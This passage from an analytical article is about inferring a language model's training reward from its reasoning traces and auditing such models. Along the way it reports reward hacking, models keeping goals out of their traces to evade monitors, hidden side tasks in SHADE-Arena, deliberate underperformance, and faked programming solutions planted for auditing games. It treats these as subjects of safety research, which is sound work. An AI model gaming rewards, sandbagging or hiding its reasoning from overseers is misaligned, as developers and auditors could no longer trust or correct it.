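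One test used responses from a single 3-billion-parameter model, some to questions with a leaked answer and some to questions without one. In mathematics, TRACE had an F1 of nearly 1.0 and the monitor about 0.7. In code, TRACE had an F1 of 0.6 and the monitor below 0.1. TRACE's F1 also rose above 0.8 when only a quarter of the mathematics training questions contained the leaked answer, a setup closer to how a flaw might enter real training data.

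The method doesn't suit every exploit. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to write "else" without any reasoning, so there was no trace to cut. When the researchers replaced a leaked answer such as 12 with a small calculation such as 3 × 3 + 3, the model had to do the calculation in its trace, where the 72-billion-parameter monitor could detect the exploit.

The paper also presents TRACE as a way to discover unknown flaws. The researchers sorted responses into two groups by their scores and had a language model compare the groups. The model correctly identified the problem numbers as the leak, but the researchers had already told it in the prompt that the exploiting cases typically had hints at the start of the question, so the result is weak evidence that the method would uncover a flaw nobody suspected.

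### When the score moves for other reasons

A rising TRACE score doesn't always mean exploitation, and the starting model's score isn't a stable baseline. In the main experiments, which used RLOO, the score stayed flat in models trained without a planted flaw. When the researchers trained such a model with GRPO, its score fell during training. They take this as a sign that the model was relying more on its full reasoning, and note that the fall widens the gap from exploiting models. The fall also makes exploitation easier to miss, because if a model starts to exploit its reward after ordinary training has lowered its score, the score could rise considerably before passing the original threshold.

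Ordinary training could raise the score too. Suppose a model always finds the answer after 500 tokens and then checks it for another 500. It can answer correctly from halfway through the trace, so it scores about 0.5. If training leads it to check for 1,500 tokens, the first 500 tokens are only a quarter of the trace and the score rises to 0.75. A length penalty that removed the checking would lower the score. Wang, Joshi and colleagues recognise that such overthinking can inflate the score and suggest measuring the inflation on questions without flaws, but leave this to future work.

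TRACE also requires access that an outside auditor may not have. The auditor must be able to make the model continue from a shortened trace, which rules out services that reject prefilled text, and needs the earlier model to set a threshold. The auditor also needs the reward, and this requirement is harder to meet. The model that exploited the faulty checker gave various negative answers at different cuts, and only someone who knows that the checker accepts negative numbers would count these as early successes. Without the developer's checker, the auditor could measure how early the model settles on its final answer, as earlier researchers did with truncation. That would catch a copied answer but might miss a model whose wrong answers keep changing.

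Researchers at EleutherAI inserted reasoning instead of removing it. They fine-tuned a copy of a model on exploits with no reasoning, had the copy write reasoning, and gave the opening words of that reasoning to the original model at successive training checkpoints. They then estimated how often the original would exploit a flaw without those words. Early in training the estimates were too low by a factor of 100 to 100,000, but their trend correctly predicted which exploits would become common. The task was easy because it mostly involved distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models trained on other things. All the training was by imitation. More usefully, the researchers found that most early exploits came from traces that didn't mention exploiting anything, so someone reading those traces for signs of intent would have missed them.

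Even a correct TRACE result leaves the reward largely unknown. Models scored high both when they copied a leaked answer that a sound checker accepted and when they gave a wrong answer that a faulty checker accepted. To tell these cases apart, the auditor has to guess what the shortcut is and alter it, for example by changing the problem number to see whether the model's answer changes with it.

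## Models whose reasoning was graded by accident

Most of the experiments so far used small models whose rewards the researchers had chosen. In April and May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that they had accidentally trained some much larger commercial models with trace grading, meaning that the reward could depend on the contents of the reasoning trace. These disclosures make the models a useful test of the approach. Some developers grade traces on purpose, for example to reward keeping to one language. Anthropic and OpenAI try to avoid it because a model that loses reward for what its trace reveals may learn to reveal less. OpenAI looked for such an effect with far better access than an outside auditor would have, and found no clear change.

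### What the companies disclosed

In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's traces in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a task). The error affected only computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, though Anthropic gives the 8% figure only for Mythos Preview. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes an earlier, separate error in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT is short for chain of thought). That error affected less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples, mostly near the end of training.

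In May, OpenAI disclosed that language models grading some of its models' attempts during reinforcement learning could see the reasoning traces. Its post, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, lists the affected models as GPT-5.4 Thinking, the mini versions of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. The newer GPT-5.5 was not affected. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts, according to OpenAI's post, as cited in Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

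These percentages measure how often the reward code could see a trace, not how often the trace changed the reward. A program that checks whether a spreadsheet has the right total gives the same score whatever the trace contains, but a preference model that reads the whole transcript might mark down a trace that includes "I'll make up the last few rows". In the comments on Redwood's post about Anthropic, one reader argued that the affected Claude tasks were of the spreadsheet-checking kind, so the exposure should have had no effect. Another replied that even a reward model judging only task completion would naturally penalize a stated plan to cheat. Anthropic reports that preference models saw the traces in some cases, which favours the second view.

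OpenAI discovered the accidental grading by using a new automated system that scans training runs for it. The company was already monitoring its models' traces for misbehaviour, but that monitoring hadn't revealed the grading. Outsiders hadn't noticed either. Before OpenAI's disclosure, Redwood had praised the company for apparently keeping traces out of the reward, partly because its models readily describe their intent to misbehave. Redwood's examples came from o3, which isn't on OpenAI's list of affected models. It may well have been right about o3, but it would have been a mistake to assume the same of later models.

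Someone with access to the reward code could have found Anthropic's larger error quite easily. Redwood suggests inspecting 100 random samples of the reward code's inputs. If 8% of all inputs contained reasoning traces, the chance that none of the 100 samples would contain one is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had less than a 1% chance of finding the earlier Opus 4.6 error.

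### How OpenAI looked for an effect

If seeing the trace doesn't change a grader's scores, the model has nothing to learn from the exposure. OpenAI compared graders that saw the traces with "blind" graders that didn't. The two kinds agreed about as often as two blind graders with slightly different prompts, which rules out a large influence but not a small one. Redwood thinks the two blind graders could plausibly disagree on 3% of attempts because of the wording alone, in which case the comparison couldn't show whether traces had changed the score on 1%. It suggests that a more informative number would be the average difference between the two kinds of graders' scores, divided by the standard deviation of the reward.

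OpenAI also tracked a monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its output, in this case the trace. The score comes from Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*. In one of their tests, a model gets a programming task that can't be done honestly, so a program that passes the checks must have cheated. Another language model reads the trace and judges whether the first one cheated. The score is

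share of cheating traces flagged × share of honest traces cleared

A monitor that flags 80% of cheating traces and clears 95% of honest ones scores 0.76. Flipping a coin scores 0.25, and flagging every trace scores 0. Unlike plain accuracy, the score doesn't depend directly on how often the model cheats, which is useful because training also changes how often it cheats. OpenAI has released part of the test suite, so outsiders can run that part on any model that returns full traces.

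The score stayed fairly constant through the stages of training in which graders saw traces. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, presumably with the traces hidden from graders, and found the score unaffected. A rerun is probably the best of the four kinds of evidence, because it can hold the rest of the training process fixed. OpenAI did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

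In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately trained models with varying amounts of trace grading and looked for changes in particular properties, such as how confident the trace sounded. The properties it measured didn't change, even though all but one of the experiments used more graded samples than any of the released models had. OpenAI concluded that there were "no clear reductions" in monitorability but acknowledged that it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

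Anthropic has less evidence. It does not know whether the error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets plausible. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time with long traces, up from roughly zero for earlier models. Mythos Preview is also more capable than those models, so the increase is weak evidence that the error had an effect. According to a reader's comment on Redwood's post, which cites an Anthropic system card, traces were exposed in 7.8% of episodes for Opus 4.7 and far fewer for Opus 4.8, with no significant effect on success in SHADE-Arena.

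### What a steady score can miss

Guan and colleagues tested how sensitive their score was by rewarding a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini for uninformative traces. When the reward discouraged anything that helped predict the model's later actions, the score fell sharply, mainly because the traces became very short. When it discouraged only three topics, including talk of exploiting the reward, the score fell slightly on one of 13 evaluations and showed no general decline. The researchers suspect that these topics came up too rarely in training for the reward to have much effect. Accidental grading could easily resemble this narrower reward, so a steady score is weak evidence that no specific content has disappeared from the traces.

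Redwood's review gives the example of a grader that lowers the score only for traces that mention a goal of gaining power, which make up 0.1% of the graded traces. The model learns to stop mentioning the goal, but its traces are otherwise unchanged, so the monitorability score stays the same. The grader comparison wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the trace would change the score on only one attempt in a thousand.

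The penalty in this example would apply to 0.1% of 1.5% of attempts, which is 1.5 in 100,000. Redwood's review gives 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high. The error matters because Redwood argues that OpenAI's training is so large that even this fraction could exceed the training in almost all published research on the subject. Redwood roughly guesses that the run used ten trillion tokens. About 150 billion of those would be in graded attempts, including 150 million in attempts that mention the goal. Assuming 10,000 tokens per attempt, the grader would penalize up to 15,000 attempts, rather than the 150,000 implied by Redwood's fraction.

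Fifteen thousand examples might still teach a model to avoid one topic, but the pressure would weaken as the model learned, because fewer traces would mention the goal. The corrected figure makes Redwood's example less worrying but doesn't rule it out.

Redwood still mostly agrees with OpenAI. It estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing these models. It puts the chance that the models learned to leave power-seeking goals or other worrying things out of their traces at perhaps 3%. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they considered the example unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. They may have read enough traces to notice something that happens once in a thousand. Redwood also expects that a model trained this way would still reveal most harmful actions in its traces; the main loss would be evidence about its goals.

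### How many traces an auditor would need

Suppose an auditor wants to check for this change, where a behaviour appeared in 0.1% of traces before the graded stage and in none afterwards. An auditor who already knows the earlier rate needs to test only the later model. If the rate were still 0.1%, the chance of seeing no examples in n traces would be 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% at 2,995 traces. So about 3,000 traces without an example would be reasonable evidence that the behaviour had become rarer.

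An auditor who doesn't know the earlier rate has to sample both models. Suppose the auditor takes the same number of traces from each and finds k examples from the earlier model and none from the later one. If the true rates were equal, each example would be equally likely to come from either model, so the chance of this result would be 1 in 2ᵏ. That is 6.3% for four examples and 3.1% for five, so the auditor needs at least five to get below 5%. Five thousand traces from the earlier model would contain five examples on average, but at least five only 56% of the time. To have an 80% chance of finding at least five, the auditor needs about 6,700 traces from each model.

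Nobody is likely to read 13,400 long traces, so the auditor would have a language model label them. If the labeler caught every real example but also wrongly flagged 0.5% of the other traces, the auditor would have to distinguish flag rates of roughly 0.6% and 0.5%, which would take about 68,000 traces from each model. It would be easier to have a person check the flagged traces, since only about 74 of the original 13,400 would be flagged.

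The auditor also has to sample the right tasks. If the behaviour occurred only on the tasks with graded traces, it would appear in 1.5 of every 100,000 attempts across the whole training mix. An auditor who sampled from that mix would need about 450,000 traces from each model.

A well-funded auditor could manage even the larger numbers, but would find it harder to get full traces and a copy of the model from before the graded stage, and to guess well what disappeared. OpenAI and Anthropic give customers only summaries of the traces. An auditor without a good guess who tested 100 topics at the 5% level could expect up to five false alarms.

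### Other reasons for traces to disclose less

Strong training pressure on reasoning traces can change what they disclose. But disclosure can also fall when the reward depends only on the task, so an auditor who saw a drop still wouldn't know what caused it.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on three tasks, each with a flaw that let the model earn the reward without doing the work. A monitor judged from the trace whether the model was exploiting the flaw. On mathematics problems and on translating theorems into the proof language Lean, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even though the reward ignored the trace. The model wrote what looked like genuine reasoning and then gave an answer that exploited the flaw. Adding a reward for passing the monitor lowered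 its accuracy further on both tasks and also lowered it on the third task, programming.

A different measure of disclosure gave nearly the opposite result. A judge model rated how completely each trace explained the answer, on a scale from 0 to 4. Adding the monitor reward raised the average from 2.1 to 3.3 in mathematics and from 0.8 to 1.7 in programming, but barely changed it for Lean. So the traces that misled the monitor more often looked more complete. Readability ratings were close to 4 throughout, so they don't help tell these rewards apart.

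Disclosure also varies during ordinary training. Guan and colleagues tracked the monitorability score through the reinforcement learning of early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, neither of which is on OpenAI's list of affected models. In both runs the score rose at first and then mostly held steady, but it dropped noticeably midway through the Codex Max run. The score largely rose and fell with the length of the traces, so a length penalty or a token limit could plausibly lower it.

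The choice of training problems also matters. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models with rewards only for accuracy and format. In the first 300 steps, the best score exceeded the starting score for every kind of training data, by between 0.06 for science and 0.17 for instruction following. Picking the best checkpoint overstates these early gains. Over the next 500 steps, the score rose another 0.09 when training used the full mixture of data but fell 0.04 when it used mathematics alone.

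Models can also learn reticence by imitation. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Anthropic says this chain goes back to models that did have some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Mythos Preview also sometimes writes trace-like text in its visible replies, where rewards do apply, and habits learned there could spread to the traces. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Claude models' traces disclose significantly less of their reasoning than those of OpenAI's models, and that spread from replies to traces is a more important cause than the accidental grading. If he's right, an auditor who compared the two companies' traces could find a real difference and attribute it to the accidental grading, even though the grading had little to do with it.

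## What an external audit could establish

An auditor who attributed how little Claude's traces disclose to the accidental grading could not know how often such attributions are wrong. Measuring this would require testing the method on many models whose rewards the tester already knows. Nobody appears to have published such a test across model families, so an auditor who infers a model's reward can't yet give an error rate.

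### A study that would supply the error rate

Researchers could train copies of base models from several families with every candidate reward: correct answers alone, step scores, preferences, a length penalty and a few mixtures. They would also have to vary the loss formula, the training problems and the token limit, because each can change traces as much as the reward does. Eight base models, six rewards and two options for each of the other three factors would require 8 × 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 384 training runs. Running only a balanced selection of the combinations would reduce the computation needed, as would using small models, although results from small models might not apply to large ones.

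About half of this design already exists. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) varies the base model, the prompts and the reward separately, and measures how well training achieves its goal. A validation study would train the same kind of models, then ask someone to infer the reward from the models' traces.

*Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a useful template for the classifier. It aims to identify the software and hardware a model runs on from the model's responses, by setting up systems with every combination of components and training a separate classifier for each component, such as the type of processor. A reward study could likewise train one classifier to detect a length penalty and another to detect a preference reward, so a mixture of the two would not need its own category. If hardware does affect the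 text, an auditor should also generate all the traces on the same system.

The researchers have to test the classifier on families of base models that it wasn't trained on. Otherwise, it could learn how a length penalty affects Qwen but fail on Llama. With eight families, they can hold out each one in turn, but that gives only eight tests of whether the method transfers, however many runs the study includes.

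Auditors should also hold out one reward from the classifier's training data and test the classifier on models trained with that reward. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) points out that classifiers which identify models by their style or chain of thought can only choose from a fixed list. A reward classifier with four options would likewise confidently assign one of the four to a model trained with a fifth.

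WildTrace, the realistic trial of membership tests, suggests two more precautions. The first is a simple baseline, like WildTrace's classifiers that had no access to the model. Here it would be a classifier that uses only accuracy and average length. If it did as well as the full version, the finer statistics would add nothing. The second concerns the threshold for a positive result. In a small-scale experiment on programming data, Zhang, Liu and Wei found that six membership tests averaged 72% accuracy with thresholds set on other programming examples. Accuracy fell to 67–69% with examples from other subjects, and to 60–64% with no labelled examples. An auditor of an unfamiliar model won't have matching examples, so the study should fix its thresholds before it tests the held-out families.

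### From an error rate to a conclusion

Suppose the study produces a test that detects 60% of models trained with a length penalty and wrongly flags 10% of those trained without one. If 20% of models had a length penalty, then among 1,000 models the test would flag 120 of the 200 with a penalty and 80 of the 800 without, so 60% of its positive results would be correct.

The assumed 20% share of models with a length penalty matters as much as the quality of the test. If half of all models had one, a positive result would be right 86% of the time. If only 5% did, it would be right 24% of the time. Nobody has surveyed the rewards that developers use, so an auditor should report this probability for several assumed shares.

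Uncertainty about the false positive rate can matter even more. If the study had only 20 models without a penalty and wrongly flagged two of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. A positive result would be right more than 90% of the time at the low end of that range, but only about a third of the time at the high end. With 400 such models, the range would narrow to roughly 7% to 13%, but only if the models were independent, and many copies of a few base models would not be.

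It is tempting to strengthen a weak test by adding a second signature. Suppose the first is short traces and the second is few uses of "wait", and that each on its own has the same 60% and 10% rates. How much the second adds depends on how often the two occur together:

| Models flagged, out of 1,000 | With a penalty (200) | Without (800) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short traces | 120 | 80 | 60% |
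| Both signatures, if independent | 72 | 8 | 90% |
| Both, if they often occur together | 96 | 40 | 71% |
| Both, if they always occur together | 120 | 80 | 60% |

The second row assumes that a short-trace model is no more likely than any other model in its column to use "wait" rarely. That is implausible because a shorter trace has less room for the word. In the third row, 80% of the short-trace models with a penalty also use "wait" rarely, as do 50% of those without one. An auditor who multiplied the two results as if they were independent would report 90% confidence when the correct figure was 71%. The validation study could measure the overlap by counting how often models in each group show both signatures.

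### Recovering a reward from checkpoints

The closest published method, from *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026), solves an easier problem. It aims to describe a reward in plain words, given a model's training checkpoints and the reward's score for any response. A language model compares responses to the same prompt from successive checkpoints and proposes an objective, such as making responses longer. The algorithm keeps the proposal that best explains the scores, then repeats the search on prompts whose scores are still poorly explained.

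The result was checked by training new models on the objectives that the method had found. These models earned more than 90% as much real reward as models trained on the real reward directly. This ratio does not subtract what the model earned before training. If the untrained model already earned 80%, a new model at 90% would have made only half the improvement that direct training produced.

One test used a public reward model meant to promote helpfulness. In 20 of 34 trials, the method found an undesirable objective that this reward model encouraged, such as more willingness to discuss illegal acts. The method seems to rely on intermediate training checkpoints. In a smaller comparison, it found such objectives in three of four trials with all the checkpoints, but in only one of four with just the first and last.

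An outside auditor rarely has the checkpoints and almost never has the reward scores. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin knew of no earlier method even for their setting. Their method would suit a developer, or a regulator with full access, who has a learned reward model and wants to know what it actually rewards.

### Audits of models with planted behaviours

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden flaw and another tries to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model they had trained to exploit its reward and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found the hidden objective. In another game, auditors who could only question the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

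*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) explains that games with human auditors are hard to repeat, because people can't replay a game once they know the answer and recruiting enough experts for reliable statistics is nearly impossible. AuditBench therefore uses an AI investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or faking solutions to impossible programming tasks. They trained some versions on conversations that showed the behaviour and others on invented documents that described it, then trained all of them not to confess.

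The investigator, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses. An audit counted as successful if any guess was right, which is a generous standard.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with the same help | 51.6% |
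| Reports from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the network's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Without the helper model, the investigator had to write its own prompts for the three best techniques, and its success rate was about the same as with ordinary chat. It never used raw-text continuation in two thirds of the audits where that was available. Sheshadri and colleagues class all three techniques as black-box tools because they don't use the network's internals, but the techniques require more control over the input than many commercial services allow.

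The way the behaviour was trained into the model affected the success rate at least as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents, and in 22.2% of audits of the hardest group, which had learned it from conversations and had been trained more strongly against confessing. In the hardest group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. A reward study that planted its rewards in only one way could therefore give a very misleading error rate.

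In one failure, the investigator missed that some of the models faked programming solutions by writing in the expected test results. A tool that identifies concepts in the network's activity found features related to competitive programming problems, yet the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. It had relevant evidence but didn't form the right hypothesis, which is also the main difficulty for an auditor who doesn't know what a developer rewarded.

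AuditBench can't show whether reasoning traces help auditors, because it uses Llama 3.3, which is not a reasoning model. Individual examples are mixed. In an audit published by Anthropic, a model's extended thinking explicitly mentioned a "hidden goal to sabotage Anthropic". In an example from *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model passed the visible tests with a table of memorised answers, but its trace contained only generic reasoning about edge cases.

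Traces and answers can also falsely suggest that a model has a hidden goal. According to the auditor's instructions in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a model with no planted behaviour still invents a goal when a prompt tells it that it has one. The invented goals tend to be generic and to vary between answers, so it is sensible to ask many times in separate conversations.

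### Matching claims to access

Because different rewards can favour the same traces, an auditor should usually say only what training favoured. How much even that claim can cover depends on access:

| Access | What an auditor could claim | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers and token counts | Traces are short for their accuracy, or wrong answers run much longer than right ones | Token limit, loss formula, problem difficulty, reasoning setting |
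| Full traces | The model keeps to one language, splits its steps oddly or rarely revises | Imitation, habits of the base model |
| Full traces and probabilities from the trained and reference models | Training favoured shorter or tidier traces among equally correct ones | Imitation between the two versions, habits that spread from other tasks |
| Checkpoints as well | A habit appeared during a particular stage | Several rewards in the same stage |

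If an auditor has only summaries and uses a trained model to reconstruct the full traces, statistics from the reconstructions would describe the traces in that model's training set at least as much as the audited model's. The reconstructing model learns from its training set how long a trace should be and how often to write "wait". Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov trained such a model for DeepSeek-R1, and its reconstructions were on average only 6% shorter than the originals, but its training examples were R1's own traces.

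An auditor may have to use a substitute for the true base model as the reference. In a small-scale membership experiment on an OLMo 3 model, Zhang, Liu and Wei got an AUC of 0.82 with the true base model as the reference and 0.83 with an unrelated Qwen base model. That is encouraging for membership tests, which compare similar examples. A substitute is riskier for identifying rewards, because any difference in style between the two model families would look like an effect of training.

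### Disguise, deliberate and accidental

A developer who wanted to hide a reward could rewrite some traces and fine-tune the finished model on them. Such rewriting is already practical. *TraceForge* (2026) keeps a strong teacher's answers but supplies new reasoning in the style of the student's own model family. This is meant to teach the student better, but it would presumably also leave fewer of the teacher's phrases in the student's output. That would weaken provenance tracing, which *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) says can identify a student's true teacher only "to some extent" even when no one has disguised the traces.

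Ordinary fine-tuning can erase the evidence by accident. In *Preserving the trace*, Li and Debnath (2026) fine-tuned reasoning models from three families on data that contained answers but no reasoning, and the traces became empty. Someone who saw only the resulting models could easily suspect that they had been trained with an extreme length penalty.

A small amount of data can change how a model handles its traces. For METR, an AI evaluation organisation, Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) fine-tuned four models on 240 examples each, in which the traces followed instructions such as avoiding commas or staying under a word limit. On a separate set of mostly different instructions, average compliance rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. This is still low, but a developer who wanted to disguise a model's traces would use more examples and train on the exact style it wanted.

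Models are much worse at changing their own traces on request. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes a test of 13 reasoning models with instructions such as writing the trace in lowercase or avoiding certain words. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, and telling them that someone was monitoring them raised compliance only slightly. The paper behind the post, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026), reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 5% of the time when asked to reason about a genetics problem without the word "chromosome". Compliance fell more than tenfold during one reinforcement learning run on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model.

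An auditor therefore has some reason to think that a model won't tidy up its traces for an audit unprompted. This evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, because part of the model's difficulty in controlling its traces comes from the first word. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, found that Qwen3-32B began its traces with "Okay" with 99.89% probability. Preventing it from starting with "Okay" or "Alright" raised average compliance from 7.8% to 25.4%, and adding a worked example to the prompt raised it to 49%. A model concealing something wouldn't need an unusual opening, so the standard tests may understate its control.

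A model's compliance with instructions about its reasoning traces might itself be a sign of training pressure on those traces. Chen Yueh-Han, the paper's first author, has guessed that such pressure from Anthropic explains why Claude 3.7 Sonnet controlled its traces unusually well. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a later model, gives this guess little support. It is one of the models whose traces OpenAI accidentally graded, but it complied only 0.3% of the time when its traces were 10,000 characters long, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. However, the grading covered so few attempts that it hardly tests the guess, and model size and trace length also affect compliance.

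### Reward code, logs and legal duties

An auditor with the developer's records can skip most of this inference. They can check the reward code for a length penalty and its size, and use the training logs to see how each part of the reward changed during the run.

Records also have gaps. If the reward comes from a preference model, the code may contain little more than a call to a neural network, and nobody has written down everything the network rewards. The code for an answer checker may contain a fault that nobody has noticed. In both cases, an auditor would still have to examine how the trained model behaves.

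Some auditors have a legal route to such records. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. The documentation must cover the training methods, the main design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for", though a vague sentence about accuracy and helpfulness might satisfy that last requirement. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and request access to source code, but the Act doesn't specify whether this includes reward code.

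The Act set August 2025 as the start of the documentation duty for new models and August 2026 as the start of the Commission's power to impose fines. It exempts open-source models from that duty unless they pose what it calls systemic risk. These provisions help only regulators, because customers and academics have no right to see the documentation. Amendments may have changed them, so it is worth checking the Act's current text.

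Outsiders can otherwise see records only if the developer agrees. Before OpenAI published its investigation of the accidental grading, it shared a draft with Redwood Research and revised it in response to the most important criticisms. Redwood wants AI companies to make this kind of outside review a regular policy.

### Checking a developer's statement

Trace statistics are more useful for checking a specific statement than for identifying a reward from scratch. If a developer says that it used no length penalty, the auditor has only one hypothesis to test and can choose the most sensitive test for it. Suppose that 5% of such statements are false. With the earlier 60% detection rate and 10% false-positive rate, a positive result raises the chance that the statement is false to 24%, and a negative result lowers it to about 2%. A 24% chance is a good reason to ask for the training configuration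 but far too low to justify an accusation.

OpenAI and Anthropic both graded reasoning traces without knowing it, so an honest answer to a question about their rewards would have been wrong. An independent check is valuable for catching this kind of mistake. But an outsider's statistical analysis of the traces would almost certainly have missed this one, since OpenAI itself found no clear effect from the grading.

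The strongest argument that trace statistics add little to an audit is that full traces and a reference model usually have to come from the developer, and a developer willing to provide them could provide the reward code instead. If the developer refuses, the auditor has only token counts and summaries. A developer who intends to deceive can also fine-tune the model to remove the evidence.

Open-weight models are the main exception, because a developer may publish both a base model and a finished one without fully disclosing the reward. Alibaba did this with Qwen3-8B, so anyone can generate full traces from that model and compute the log ratios. But Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B largely by distillation, so a signature found this way might come from the reward used to train a larger model whose base version the auditor doesn't have.
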